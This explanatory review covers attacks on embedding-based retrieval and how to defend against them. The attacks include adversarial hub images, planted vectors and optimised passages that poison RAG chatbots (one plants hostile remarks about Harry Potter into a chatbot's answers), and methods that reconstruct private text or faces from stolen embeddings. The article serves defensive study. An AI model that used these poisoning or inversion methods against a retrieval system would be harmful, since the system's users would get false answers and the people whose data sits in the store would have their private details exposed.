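Cosine similarity ignores the centroid's short length, so the centroid's advantage has to come from its direction. Suppose the average cosine similarity between two unit vectors in a large set is s. The squared length of the centroid is the average of all these similarities, so its length is √s. The centroid's average cosine similarity with the vectors is also √s, which is larger than s when s is between 0 and 1. For example, if the texts in a set have an average similarity of 0.25 with one another, the centroid has an average similarity of 0.5 with them. Many text models produce vectors that cluster in one part of the space, so s is usually above zero.

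A central item comes first in a search only if it is closer to the query than every other stored item, not just the average one. The more items a database holds, the more likely it is that one of them is closer to the query than the centre is. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that, for normally distributed vectors, the centre is likely to come first if the participation ratio is large compared with the logarithm of the number of items. In their tests on real text embeddings, with databases of up to 100,000 items, the centre of the whole database came first less often as the database grew. But when they divided the vectors into clusters of about 100, the centre of a vector's own cluster was closer to it than any other stored vector in at least 74% of cases by cosine similarity, and in at least 84% by Euclidean distance.

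Li and colleagues found almost no stored vectors close to the centre, either of the whole database or of single clusters. One likely reason is that a real document is about something in particular, which moves its embedding away from the average. An item that an attacker places at the centre therefore has few real documents nearby to compete with.

### One picture for 21,000 captions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) made hubs deliberately in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. They used a standard collection of 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions, where the task is to find the right photograph for each caption. They computed the embeddings with ImageBind, a model that embeds pictures, text and sound in one space. The researchers then altered a picture until its embedding lay close to the centroid of 100 captions' embeddings. No colour value changed by more than 16 on a scale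 of 0 to 255, so the picture could still show whatever the attacker wanted, such as an advertisement.

If the photographs shared first place evenly, each would come first for five captions. No natural hub came first for more than 102. The altered picture came first for an average of 21,136 captions over 100 repetitions with different pictures and captions.

This works because CLIP-style training leaves even matching pictures and captions far apart. In ImageBind, a caption and its own photograph have an average cosine similarity of 0.311. Two captions have an average similarity of 0.219, so the formula above predicts that their centre has an average similarity of √0.219, or 0.47, with the captions. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. The altered picture did not quite reach the centre, but its average similarity with the captions was 0.392, which is still higher than the average between a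 caption and its own photograph.

The hub mostly affected the top result. The share of captions with a correct photograph in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with one in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one hub fills only one place. A search app that shows ten pictures would still be useful, but a program that uses only the top result would usually get the planted picture.

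Searching for pictures with another picture was harder to disrupt. In a test with photographs of birds and a gallery of only 200 pictures, the hub came first for 5.5% of queries, although it reached the top ten for 87.7%. Pictures are closer to other pictures than to text, so a hub needs a higher similarity to rank first.

Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for single concepts, using the centroid of related captions only. When they grouped captions by their embeddings, each hub came first for every caption in its group. This result looks better than it is because they tested each hub on the same captions they built it from. The hubs came first for 72–97% of captions from three other collections.

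### Vectors planted at many centres

An attacker who can write vectors directly into a database can capture many searches without altering a picture. Li and colleagues planted vectors at the centre and attached whatever text they liked. When the planted vectors made up about 1% of the database and all lay near one global centre, they filled roughly 30% of the places in top-ten results. Their share was no higher because a single centre is too far from most subjects.

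The researchers then divided each database into more than 3,000 clusters and spread the planted vectors across the cluster centres. In their summary, they say the planted vectors took roughly 80% of top-ten places, but their detailed figures come near that for only one of three collections. The ranges below cover three embedding models.

| Collection | Top-ten places filled by planted vectors | Searches with at least one planted vector in the top ten |
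|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

In MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, one per cent means 88,000 planted vectors, whereas the picture attack used one altered image.

The planted vectors also made a RAG system's answers less accurate. Its F1 score, which here measures how closely its answers match the correct ones, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder set of questions.

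Most RAG systems compute their own embeddings from the documents, so an attacker can't choose a vector freely and has to find a text that produces it. The realistic way to plant vectors is through a dataset shared with precomputed embeddings, on sites such as Hugging Face. In the experiments, planted vectors filled 71–76% of the top-ten places in searches of three such public datasets.

Anyone who downloads such a dataset can discard the planted vectors by recomputing the embeddings from the text. If recomputing all of them is impractical, checking a sample may be enough to expose the planted ones. If 1% of the vectors don't match their texts, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one mismatch.

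### Passages aimed at one subject

Text is harder to adjust than a picture because an attacker can only replace whole words or tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, searched for wording that moves a passage's embedding towards the centroid of a set of queries. Each passage began with the attacker's message, such as a hostile remark about Harry Potter, followed by 100 tokens of optimised, usually meaningless text.

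Ben-Tov and Sharif tried to write passages that would reach everyone who asked about a given subject. They chose eight subjects, used half of the real queries on each to write the passages, and tested them on the other half. When they added ten passages to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO, at least one of the ten ranked in the top ten results for more than half of the test queries, on average, in six of the nine embedding models.

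Unrelated queries were much harder to capture. A single passage reached the top ten for none of them, and 100 passages reached it for 5–20% of them in most models. The altered picture had come first for 85% of captions, but the photographs it was ranked against barely matched their own captions, whereas a question and a passage that answers it are usually much closer together.

Models that rank by dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, because a longer vector gets a higher score. If the query vector has length 1, a relevant passage whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query scores 0.9, while a planted passage whose vector has length 5 and a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.5. In Contriever, a much-studied model that ranks by dot product, one planted passage reached the top ten for every query on its subject.

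The researchers also tried ten of their finished passages in OpenWebUI, a program that lets a chatbot answer from a user's own files. They hid the passages in the first Harry Potter book and asked 20 questions about the character. For 65% of the questions, the three passages that the program retrieved included at least one planted passage, compared with 5% when the researchers inserted the hostile message without the optimised text. The chatbot's answers were negative about Harry Potter in 35% of cases, compared with none before.

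Simple filters can catch passages like these by looking for unnatural wording or unusually long vectors, but Ben-Tov and Sharif found that an attacker who expects a filter can make it less effective.

### Newer retrieval models

Many recent embedding models start from a large language model instead of a smaller network such as BERT. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) planted 50 optimised passages in each of three collections and counted how often at least one appeared in the top 20 results for new queries. The first two models in the table are the older type, built on smaller networks.

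| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (8 billion parameters) | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures may overstate the newer models' safety, because they come from HotFlip, an older way of optimising text, and from queries on every subject. Using a stronger method and queries about one subject, Ben-Tov and Sharif found the smallest version of Qwen3-Embedding about as vulnerable as the average older model. Size may explain part of the difference, since the smallest version was also weaker in the HotFlip test, with 25.1% on HotpotQA. The zeros for GTE are encouraging, but they show only that one method failed, and a better one might succeed.

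The cause of GTE's resistance is unknown. Across seven of the models, those that produced more similar embeddings on average tended to be easier to poison on MS MARCO. Ben-Tov and Sharif saw a similar pattern in their own models. A correlation across so few models can't show that this similarity causes the weakness.

### What the attacker has to know

Most of these experiments gave the attacker the embedding model's weights. This is the worst case for a company that keeps its model private, but it is realistic for the many systems that use public models. OpenWebUI, for example, uses a public embedding model by default.

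An attacker without the target model's weights can prepare an item on other models and hope that it also works on the target. In the picture experiments, this worked when the models were very similar. ImageBind builds on the same image network as one version of OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP. When the practice models included one of these two, the resulting hubs ranked first for about 76% of captions on the other. On two less similar models, the figure was below 0.3%. In the study of newer retrieval models, text passages made for one model reached the top 20 results of another in fewer than 1% of searches.

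Zhang and colleagues tried their hub on an image-search example published by Pinecone, a vector-database company, without access to the exact model it used. This was the closest they came to testing a commercial product. The hub came first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. By chance, one picture among 200 would come first for 0.5% and reach the top five for 2.5%. The example searches pictures with pictures, so we can infer little from it about a large search by text.

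Attackers also need some idea of what users will ask. The 21,136 figure relied on captions from the same collection as the test. With captions from a collection of video clips instead, the share of first places fell from 85% to 36%, and with text about birds it fell to 5%. For planted vectors, public questions often worked better than the database's own documents. Centres calculated from questions in other datasets filled more than 30% of top-ten places in 10 of 14 collections, although the attacker still needed the same embedding model.

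### Correcting the scores

The oldest defences, designed for natural hubs, compare an item's score for the current query with the scores it usually gets. If a picture scores 0.39 with nearly every caption, that score is little evidence of a match, but 0.31 is strong evidence for a photograph that scores about 0.01 with most captions. Querybank normalisation makes this comparison using a bank of typical queries. If an item often appears in the results for those queries, the method divides its score for a new query, on an exponential scale, by its scores for the most similar queries in the bank.

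In the caption test, this correction reduced the share of searches in which the altered picture ranked first from 85.1% to zero. The right photographs again ranked first in 49.7% of searches, slightly above the original 48.4%. The correction did little against hubs aimed at one concept, because a bank of typical queries contains few about that concept. The system also has to repeat the calculation whenever somebody adds an item. Otherwise, a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update.

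In tests with Contriever, the corrections that worked against planted vectors made ordinary searches worse. Li and colleagues, who planted the vectors, compared two methods. The first subtracts the centroid of the whole collection from every vector and rescales the results to length 1, which removes the shared component that favours central items. The second runs a sample of stored vectors as queries and counts how often each item appears in the results. It then takes the median count among items that appear at least once and deletes as suspicious any item with more than twice that count.

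| | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten places filled by planted vectors, no defence | 77.0% | 54.9% | 52.9% |
| The same, after subtracting the centroid | 1.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Recall in the top ten, after subtracting the centroid | 58.7% | 76.7% | 66.8% |
| Top-ten places filled, after removing suspicious items | 7.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Recall in the top ten, after removing suspicious items | 96.3% | 94.6% | 94.5% |

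A milder correction kept recall at 86–90% but left planted vectors in 65–83% of the places in the search results. Removing suspicious items did clearly better in the table, but it was much less effective when the planted vectors lay near typical questions instead of typical documents. The removal method uses stored documents as its test queries, and these rarely retrieve vectors that lie near typical questions.

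### Scanning for hubs

In February 2026, Habler and colleagues, mostly at Cisco, released a scanner that combines several signs of a hub. The main sign is how often an item appears in search results compared with the median for all items. The scanner divides the difference by the typical deviation from that median, because a few extreme hubs would distort the mean and standard deviation.

Another sign is how many subjects an item's searches cover. The scanner sorts the queries into m clusters and calculates

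spread = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_m log p_m) / log m

where pᵢ is the share of the item's appearances that come from cluster i. The spread is 1 if the appearances are equally divided among all the clusters and 0 if they all come from one. Hubs aimed at all queries averaged 0.92, and hubs aimed at one subject averaged 0.06.

The researchers planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 pictures. A reviewer who examined only the top 0.2% of items, or ten pictures, would find nine of the planted hubs. Examining the top 20 would catch all ten hubs, along with ten false alarms. In a database of a million items, reviewers would have to examine 2,000 to cover the top 0.2%.

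Most of those might be quick to dismiss. In a scan of a million ordinary MS MARCO passages, 99.9% scored no more than 5.0 and none reached 10, while the planted hubs had scored 13–17. But those hub scores came from much smaller test collections, so a hub might not stand out as clearly among a million passages. The attackers in these tests also didn't try to avoid the scanner.

Planted hubs that target one subject are easier to miss. In a collection with ten of them and 15 harmless hubs that appeared for queries of every kind, a list of ten suspects contained only harmless hubs. Scanning with queries from only the targeted subject found all ten planted hubs, but an operator has to know which subjects to scan.

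### Checking documents before they enter

A scan finds a hub only after it has entered the database, and users may retrieve it in the meantime. In June 2026, Pathak and Sharma proposed testing each document before it becomes searchable. Their check keeps a set of M sentinel queries, which stand in for what users might ask, and records the similarity τⱼ of the tenth-best result for each query qⱼ. A new document with embedding d gets the score

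h(d) = (number of sentinel queries for which d · qⱼ > τⱼ) / M

We can measure how widely a new document would appear in searches by the share of sentinel queries whose top ten results it would enter. For example, if the tenth-best result for a query has a similarity of 0.68, a new document with a similarity of 0.70 would displace it.

They tested this on 100,000 documents with 5,571 sentinel queries, and set the limit so that the check would hold back 1% of ordinary documents. At that limit, a document failed if it would enter the results of about four sentinel queries. The check caught every hub vector aimed at all queries and, in the main test, every one aimed at a single subject. When the attack had to produce real text instead of only a vector, the check caught an average of 91% of hubs over five runs and 79% in the worst run. The check added about 3% to the time needed to store a document.

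The check held back only 1.1% of useful general documents (definitions and overviews), but it held back 86% of the natural hubs because they behave just like planted ones. A person or a rule about trusted sources has to decide whether to let those through.

A separate limit for each subject brought no reliable benefit to the entry check. This differs from the scanner results because the scanner had a limited list of suspects. It gave the planted hubs high scores, but harmless hubs scored higher and filled the list. The entry check has no such list and holds back every document above the limit. Pathak and Sharma found an exception among documents about COVID-19, a distinct subject for which they had only 50 queries. There, a hub could dominate searches on its own subject and still pass either kind of check.

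### When the planted documents are not hubs

Pathak and Sharma's June paper excluded attacks on a single query and attacks that use several documents together. Their August paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), combined the two and showed that ten documents, each written to answer the same question, could fill all ten places in that question's results. The entry check admits all ten because each appears for very few other queries, so none is a hub.

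The ten documents repeated the question's wording in fluent text and added a false answer. A 7-billion-parameter language model then gave the false answer in 88% of cases, and never gave it without the planted documents. None of the passages given to the model contradicted that answer. Larger models might repeat the false answer less often, but the experiment did not include any.

Examining new documents as a group helps only partly. The best combination of group checks still let an attacker take an average of 4.5 of the ten places. Pathak and Sharma argue that no check on entry can do much better if it sees only the new documents and the sentinel queries. Their proof compares the set of all possible attacks with the set of all honest uploads. Let T be the largest difference between the probabilities that an attack and an honest upload trigger the same test, over every possible test. Then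 for any check,

share of attacks caught − share of honest uploads flagged ≤ T

If T is 0.03, a check that flags 1% of honest uploads can catch at most 4% of attacks.

The inequality is certain, so the argument depends on whether T is small. To estimate T, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of examples. It separated attacks perfectly from batches of documents already in the collection, but it could not separate them from honest uploads on obscure subjects that the sentinel queries barely cover. When set to flag 1% of a mixed stream of honest uploads, it caught only 4.2% of attacks. However, the researchers constructed the obscure uploads by moving real groups of documents to new positions in the embedding space, and it is unknown how often real uploads look like that. The classifier's failure also can't prove that T is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

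The main results of the June and August papers are therefore compatible. The June paper shows that an entry check stops most documents that would appear in many searches, and the August paper shows that it doesn't stop a group that targets one search. The August results do weaken the June paper's suggestion to add a monitor for many individually harmless documents arriving in the same region, because group checks of that kind left 4.5 places open.

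Pathak and Sharma recommend keeping the entry check for hubs and adding a second check at search time, which flags results made up mostly of recent documents that hardly any other query retrieves. An honest upload on a new subject is also recent, but many different queries soon retrieve it. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads, the second check caught every attack and flagged 1% of harmless cases. It requires a record of past searches and of when each document arrived, and its signal is weaker for popular questions because ordinary searches retrieve the planted documents too.

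## How private content is recovered from an embedding

An attacker who gets into a vector database can copy its embeddings as well as plant new ones. Embedding inversion is the reconstruction of an input, or of facts about it, from its embedding. It has disproved the common assumption, described by Elaasar and Lopes (2026) in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, that copied embeddings are harmless because nobody can turn them back into text. An organisation that deletes its documents and keeps only the embeddings, to hold less personal data, may still hold much of what the documents contained.

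### Why a useful embedding retains so much

A search system can distinguish two texts only if their embeddings differ. If a model gives every text in a collection its own embedding, each embedding identifies its text. Anyone who can run the model can test a guess, such as "Ann Lee has asthma", by embedding it and comparing the result with the stored vector. This requires no inversion method, and it works best on short entries with few possible values, such as a diagnosis.

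Embeddings also have room for a lot of detail. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits of information, so 32 tokens take about 500. An embedding of 768 numbers could hold more than that even if we kept only the sign of each number. Ordinary sentences need far fewer bits, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. The text could therefore fit, but this doesn't show that training makes the model store it.

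Exact recovery isn't guaranteed, because different texts can have the same or nearly the same embedding. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, attribute this to pooling. For example, averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the same result as averaging two copies of (0.5, 0.5). Training also brings paraphrases together so that "Can I get a refund?" and "Is a refund possible?" find the same page. And the number of possible texts grows with their length, while the embedding stays the same size.

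### Guessing and correcting

Early inversion methods recovered some of a sentence's words but not their order. Later ones used a language model trained to write a whole sentence from its embedding in a single pass. In 2023 Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced vec2text, which also checks and improves the result.

Vec2text consists of two networks. The first turns the stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text. The program then embeds this guess with the same model that produced the stolen embedding. The second network receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess. The program repeats these last two steps until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

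Suppose the original is "The patient has severe asthma" and the first guess is "The patient has a bad cold". The embeddings are similar, but the difference between them points roughly from colds towards asthma. The second network was trained on many such differences, along with the changes of wording that removed them, so it can replace the right words.

In the best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. But *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) reports that each new encoder required 5 million passages with their embeddings and two days of training on four graphics processors.

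### Inversion with less preparation

ZSinvert, which Zhang and colleagues propose instead, doesn't need a separate model trained for each encoder. An ordinary language model generates possible continuations of a text, and the program keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. Further rounds search among paraphrases of the best result. A correction model can then improve the wording. It needs training only once and works for encoders that were not used in its training.

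ZSinvert reconstructs text from its embedding. One test used the first 32 tokens of emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal messages became public after it collapsed. GPT-4 classified 82–92% of the reconstructions as leaking some information about the original email, depending on which of four encoders produced the embeddings. One email congratulated a colleague on a promotion to "MD", and its reconstruction was ungrammatical but included the congratulations, the promotion and the title.

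A reconstruction could count as revealing "any information" even if it gave away only an email's topic. The wording was usually far from the original. On an F1 score for shared words, where 100 is a perfect match, three of the encoders scored 22–35 and the fourth scored 64. These results show that an attacker can usually learn what an email is about, but they don't measure how often a particular name or figure is recovered correctly.

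ZSinvert still has to query the encoder many times. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, avoid this by using a few leaked texts together with their embeddings. They train a language model to reconstruct text from the embeddings of an encoder of their own. They then look for a matrix W that converts the victim's embeddings into that encoder's space, by minimising

‖v₁W − a₁‖² + … + ‖v_bW − a_b‖²

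where vᵢ is the victim's embedding of leaked text i, aᵢ is their own encoder's embedding of the same text, and b is the number of leaked texts. Finding W takes one calculation and no training.

With 1,000 leaked texts, the reconstructions scored 38–46 on Rouge-L, a measure from 0 to 100 of how much wording two texts share in the same order. The score was 54 when the attackers inverted their own encoder's embeddings, so the conversion lost fairly little. Vec2text scored below 20 with the same 1,000 texts. Chen and colleagues call the attack partly successful even with a single leaked text, although it then scored about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. Even with 1,000 texts, the attack recovered names, dates and numbers poorly, with an F1 score of 20–24.

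*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) had already shown that attackers didn't need to query the encoder if they had a set of leaked pairs (about 8,000 in that paper). Zero2Text, a 2026 method that Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) describe in *Embedding Inference Attack*, needs no leaked pairs but must query the encoder. It learns the conversion between the two spaces during the attack.

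### Commercial models in 2026

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes reported how well vec2text works on two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and on GTR-base, an older open model. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, or about the length of "What are the most common symptoms of iron deficiency in young women?" The table gives the share of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

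| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrases of those instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Computer code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related prompts are questions and instructions that contain words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not patient records. Many use stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can complete with little help from the embedding. The experiment didn't test vec2text without the right embedding, so we can't tell how much of the 47.4% comes from predictable wording.

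The figures also come from one configuration of one attack, with one training run for each encoder and at most five corrections per text. More corrections or a wider search might recover more, and another method might rank the encoders differently. The 92% from 2023 came from different texts and settings, so the lower numbers here don't show that encoders have become safer. They also don't show how well the attack would work on a full page, because the table includes nothing similar.

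Language may also affect how easily text can be recovered. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, reports a study that found multilingual encoders more susceptible to inversion, but the 2026 test used only English texts.

### Faces from stored templates

The embedding a face-recognition system stores is usually called a template. A program can try to recover the face by adjusting a picture until the picture's embedding matches the template. This is easier than adjusting text because colour values can change gradually.

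A program that searches only for an image with the right embedding may produce something that doesn't look like the person, or like a face at all. Sabour and colleagues showed how this can happen when they gave a picture the internal vector of an unrelated picture without visibly changing it. Attackers can avoid this problem by using a network trained to produce realistic faces.

Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) trained a network to turn templates directly into pictures of faces. They tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with a match threshold that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people. About 95% of the reconstructed faces matched the photograph behind the template, and 58% matched a different photograph of the same person. The 58% figure is more relevant to impersonation, because an attacker usually has to match a template made from a different photograph. Both figures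 come from an older face model, so they don't establish the risk for current ones.

A reconstructed face can match in a recognition system without being a good portrait, because it only has to get right the properties that the system measures. Face models are trained to ignore lighting, pose and expression, so the reconstruction network has to invent those details. If templates leak, the operator can switch to a different model and enrol everyone again, which makes the stolen vectors useless for direct comparison. But people can't change their faces, so a picture already reconstructed from those vectors may also match them in the new system.

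### Translating between embedding spaces

Every text attack described so far requires either queries to the encoder or leaked texts paired with their embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which requires only a large set of embeddings from an unknown encoder. It translates these embeddings into the space of a model the attacker has, where other methods can extract information.

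Two encoders may use different coordinates but place texts at similar distances from each other. Suppose one encoder puts texts about cooking, law and football in three clusters that are 3, 4 and 5 units apart. An unknown encoder also produces three clusters with distances of 3, 4 and 5. Only one way of pairing the clusters preserves all three distances, so we can work out which one contains the texts about law without reading any of them. If all the distances were equal, every pairing would fit equally well. Translation therefore depends on real embeddings being irregular, and would fail on the perfectly symmetrical arrangement of neural collapse.

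Vec2vec learns a translator F₁ from the first space to the second and a translator F₂ in the opposite direction. One part of its loss measures how much a vector x changes on a round trip:

‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖²

This isn't enough, because F₁ could swap law and football and F₂ could swap them back. A second part of the loss keeps the dot products between vectors the same after translation. A third uses networks that learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and trains the translators until these networks no longer can. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of these parts, the translator almost never found the right vector.

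Vec2vec, which translates embeddings from one encoder to another, was trained on two sets of a million passages with no passage in common. In tests, it translated the embedding of a new text, and the result was compared with 8,192 embeddings from the other encoder. Between encoders built on different language models, the closest embedding belonged to the same text in 82–100% of cases. Translation to and from CLIP, which embeds pictures as well as text, was much less reliable, at 0–72%.

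Results were also worse on texts unlike the training data. For patient records, translation between encoders built on different language models found the right vector in 1–60% of cases. The attacker also needs many stolen vectors. For one pair of encoders, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors but 1% with 10,000. Training is unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

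### What the vectors alone revealed

Jha and colleagues tried to infer what a patient record was about from its translated embedding. They embedded 2,673 disease descriptions and picked the ten whose embeddings were closest to the translated embedding. At least one of the ten was correct for 9–36% of records when the encoders were built on different language models, compared with 3–20% without translation. An attacker who knew the right encoder would have succeeded for 76–100% of records.

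When the two encoders were built on the same language model, the original vectors gave better results than the translated ones because the encoders' spaces were already similar enough to compare directly. A company therefore gains little by keeping its encoder secret if that encoder is closely related to a public one. Raelijohn and colleagues also showed that outsiders can sometimes identify the encoder from the documents a search system returns.

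The researchers also combined translation with ZSinvert and applied it to 50 Enron emails, using GPT-4o to judge whether the reconstructions revealed information about the originals. They did for 80% of the emails with the best pairs of encoders, though the sample was small. The leaked information included names of people and companies, financial details and lunch orders.

### Whether models converge on one geometry

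Jha and colleagues see their success as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a bridge and a sentence about the bridge are like two shadows of it.

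The proposed causes are variety of tasks and model scale. Fewer arrangements of the embedding space work for many tasks than for one, so models that can do more tasks should have more similar embedding spaces. Larger models are also more likely to be able to represent the best arrangement, if one exists. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity is limited because different sources can carry different information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

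They measured convergence by comparing nearest neighbours. Take a set of pictures with captions, and let A be the k pictures closest to one picture in a vision model. Let B be the k captions closest to its caption in a language model. The score is

(number of items whose picture is in A and whose caption is in B) / k

averaged over the whole set. If three of the ten nearest neighbours agree, the score is 0.3. On 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better also had higher scores with vision models.

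Several papers from 2026 question how much this shows. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement on larger collections of pictures. With k fixed at ten, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the score stayed stable, which suggests the models agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

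*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products of all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another. Models with more dimensions get higher CKA scores even for unrelated data. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers also raises the scores of deeper models. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the captions among the pictures and measured the scores that arose by chance. After correction, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

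Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level for the best-matching layers rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so the correction subtracts more from models that use more dimensions. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They consider convergence of the whole geometry an open question.

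They also attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the finer comparison a larger collection requires. Koepke and colleagues accept that the comparison is finer, but argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. In support, they point out that pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored 0.35–0.62 in the larger collections.

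Some of the similarity between models must come from their shared design rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 after training. However, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, although it finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

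The dispute matters less for privacy than it may seem, because vec2vec mainly translates between text encoders, which agree with one another much more than text and image models do. It needs only enough shared structure between two geometries to determine how they correspond. The weak results with CLIP are consistent with the evidence that models share less of this structure when one of them has learned from pictures.

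### Adding noise

The simplest way to make stored embeddings harder to invert is to add a small random number to each coordinate. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to an embedding of length 1 with d coordinates reduces its cosine similarity with the original to about 1/√(1 + σ²d). The table shows this similarity for 768 coordinates, alongside results from Zhang and colleagues. The search score is NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The search scores come from the original vec2text paper and cover only GTR.

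| Noise (σ) | Cosine with the original | Search score, GTR | Shared words in ZSinvert's reconstructions, four encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | above 0.999 | about 0.3 | 50–62 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | about 0.3 | 50–60 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | about 0 | 30–38 |

Adding noise of 0.01 to embeddings hardly affects search and defeats a version of vec2text trained on clean embeddings, but it gives almost no protection against ZSinvert. Noise of 0.1 makes the reconstructions much worse but also makes search useless.

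Chen and colleagues tested a noise level in between, 0.05, on five encoders. The noise reduced the Rouge-L score of their own attack from 35–43 to 21–23, compared with 12 for random vectors. They did not measure its effect on search, but accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by 1.5 to 25 percentage points. An OpenAI encoder with 1,536 coordinates lost the most. One reason may be that, under the formula, the same noise per coordinate adds up to more in a longer vector. With only 200 test examples, the smaller losses could be due to chance.

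A more formal method is local differential privacy, which adds noise to each embedding before its owner shares it. A parameter called ε limits how much anyone can infer from the result, and a lower ε requires more noise. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the attack's Rouge-L scores against this defence were 11–13, no better than with random vectors, while classification accuracy at the highest ε was almost the same as without protection. These figures suggest that the defence worked, although the paper concludes that none of the defences tested was effective. But the protected embeddings must still contain some information about the texts, since a classifier can use them, and an attack with more training data might extract it. We also don't know how this defence would affect search.

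### Secret transformations and encryption

An operator can also multiply every embedding by a secret matrix. If the matrix is a rotation, all lengths and angles stay the same, so search works as before. But the rotated embeddings are equivalent to the output of another unknown encoder, which the inversion methods above can already handle. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of the coordinates, which also preserves every distance, their attack's score fell only from 35–43 to 30–35.

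*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to multiply all embeddings by a number known only to the user. Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, and most of the information is in the direction.

Proper encryption prevents a thief who steals only the disk, and not the key, from learning anything about the texts. Search results don't get worse, because the decrypted vectors are identical to the originals. But an ordinary database has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them, and an intruder who controls the running system can read them then. Homomorphic encryption prevents this by letting a server calculate similarities without decrypting anything, but it needs far more computation, which is a serious obstacle when searching millions of items.

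### Access control

The most dependable protection is to treat an embedding like the document it encodes. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings access controls and retention periods that suit their source texts. A hospital would then give the same people access to the records and their embeddings, and delete both together, including copies in caches and backups. Zhang and colleagues advise against storing embeddings of confidential documents with any outside company the owner wouldn't trust with the documents.

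Access control doesn't change the vectors, so it doesn't reduce search quality. A search service can reduce the risk further by returning documents without their embeddings or exact similarity scores, since most users need neither. Once somebody has copied the vectors, though, the owner can't withdraw them, and later methods may recover content from them that today's methods can't.

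## What interpretability can read from these representations

Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal numbers produce its output. It could help an operator find out what a model has encoded about a person, or whether somebody has tampered with an input. Looking at which embeddings lie close together supports only modest claims, but changing a vector and watching the output can support stronger ones. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on six levels, from the lowest, where some method can recover a feature from a vector, to the highest, where an explanation of the network correctly predicts the results of experiments not used to build it.

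### Neighbours and maps

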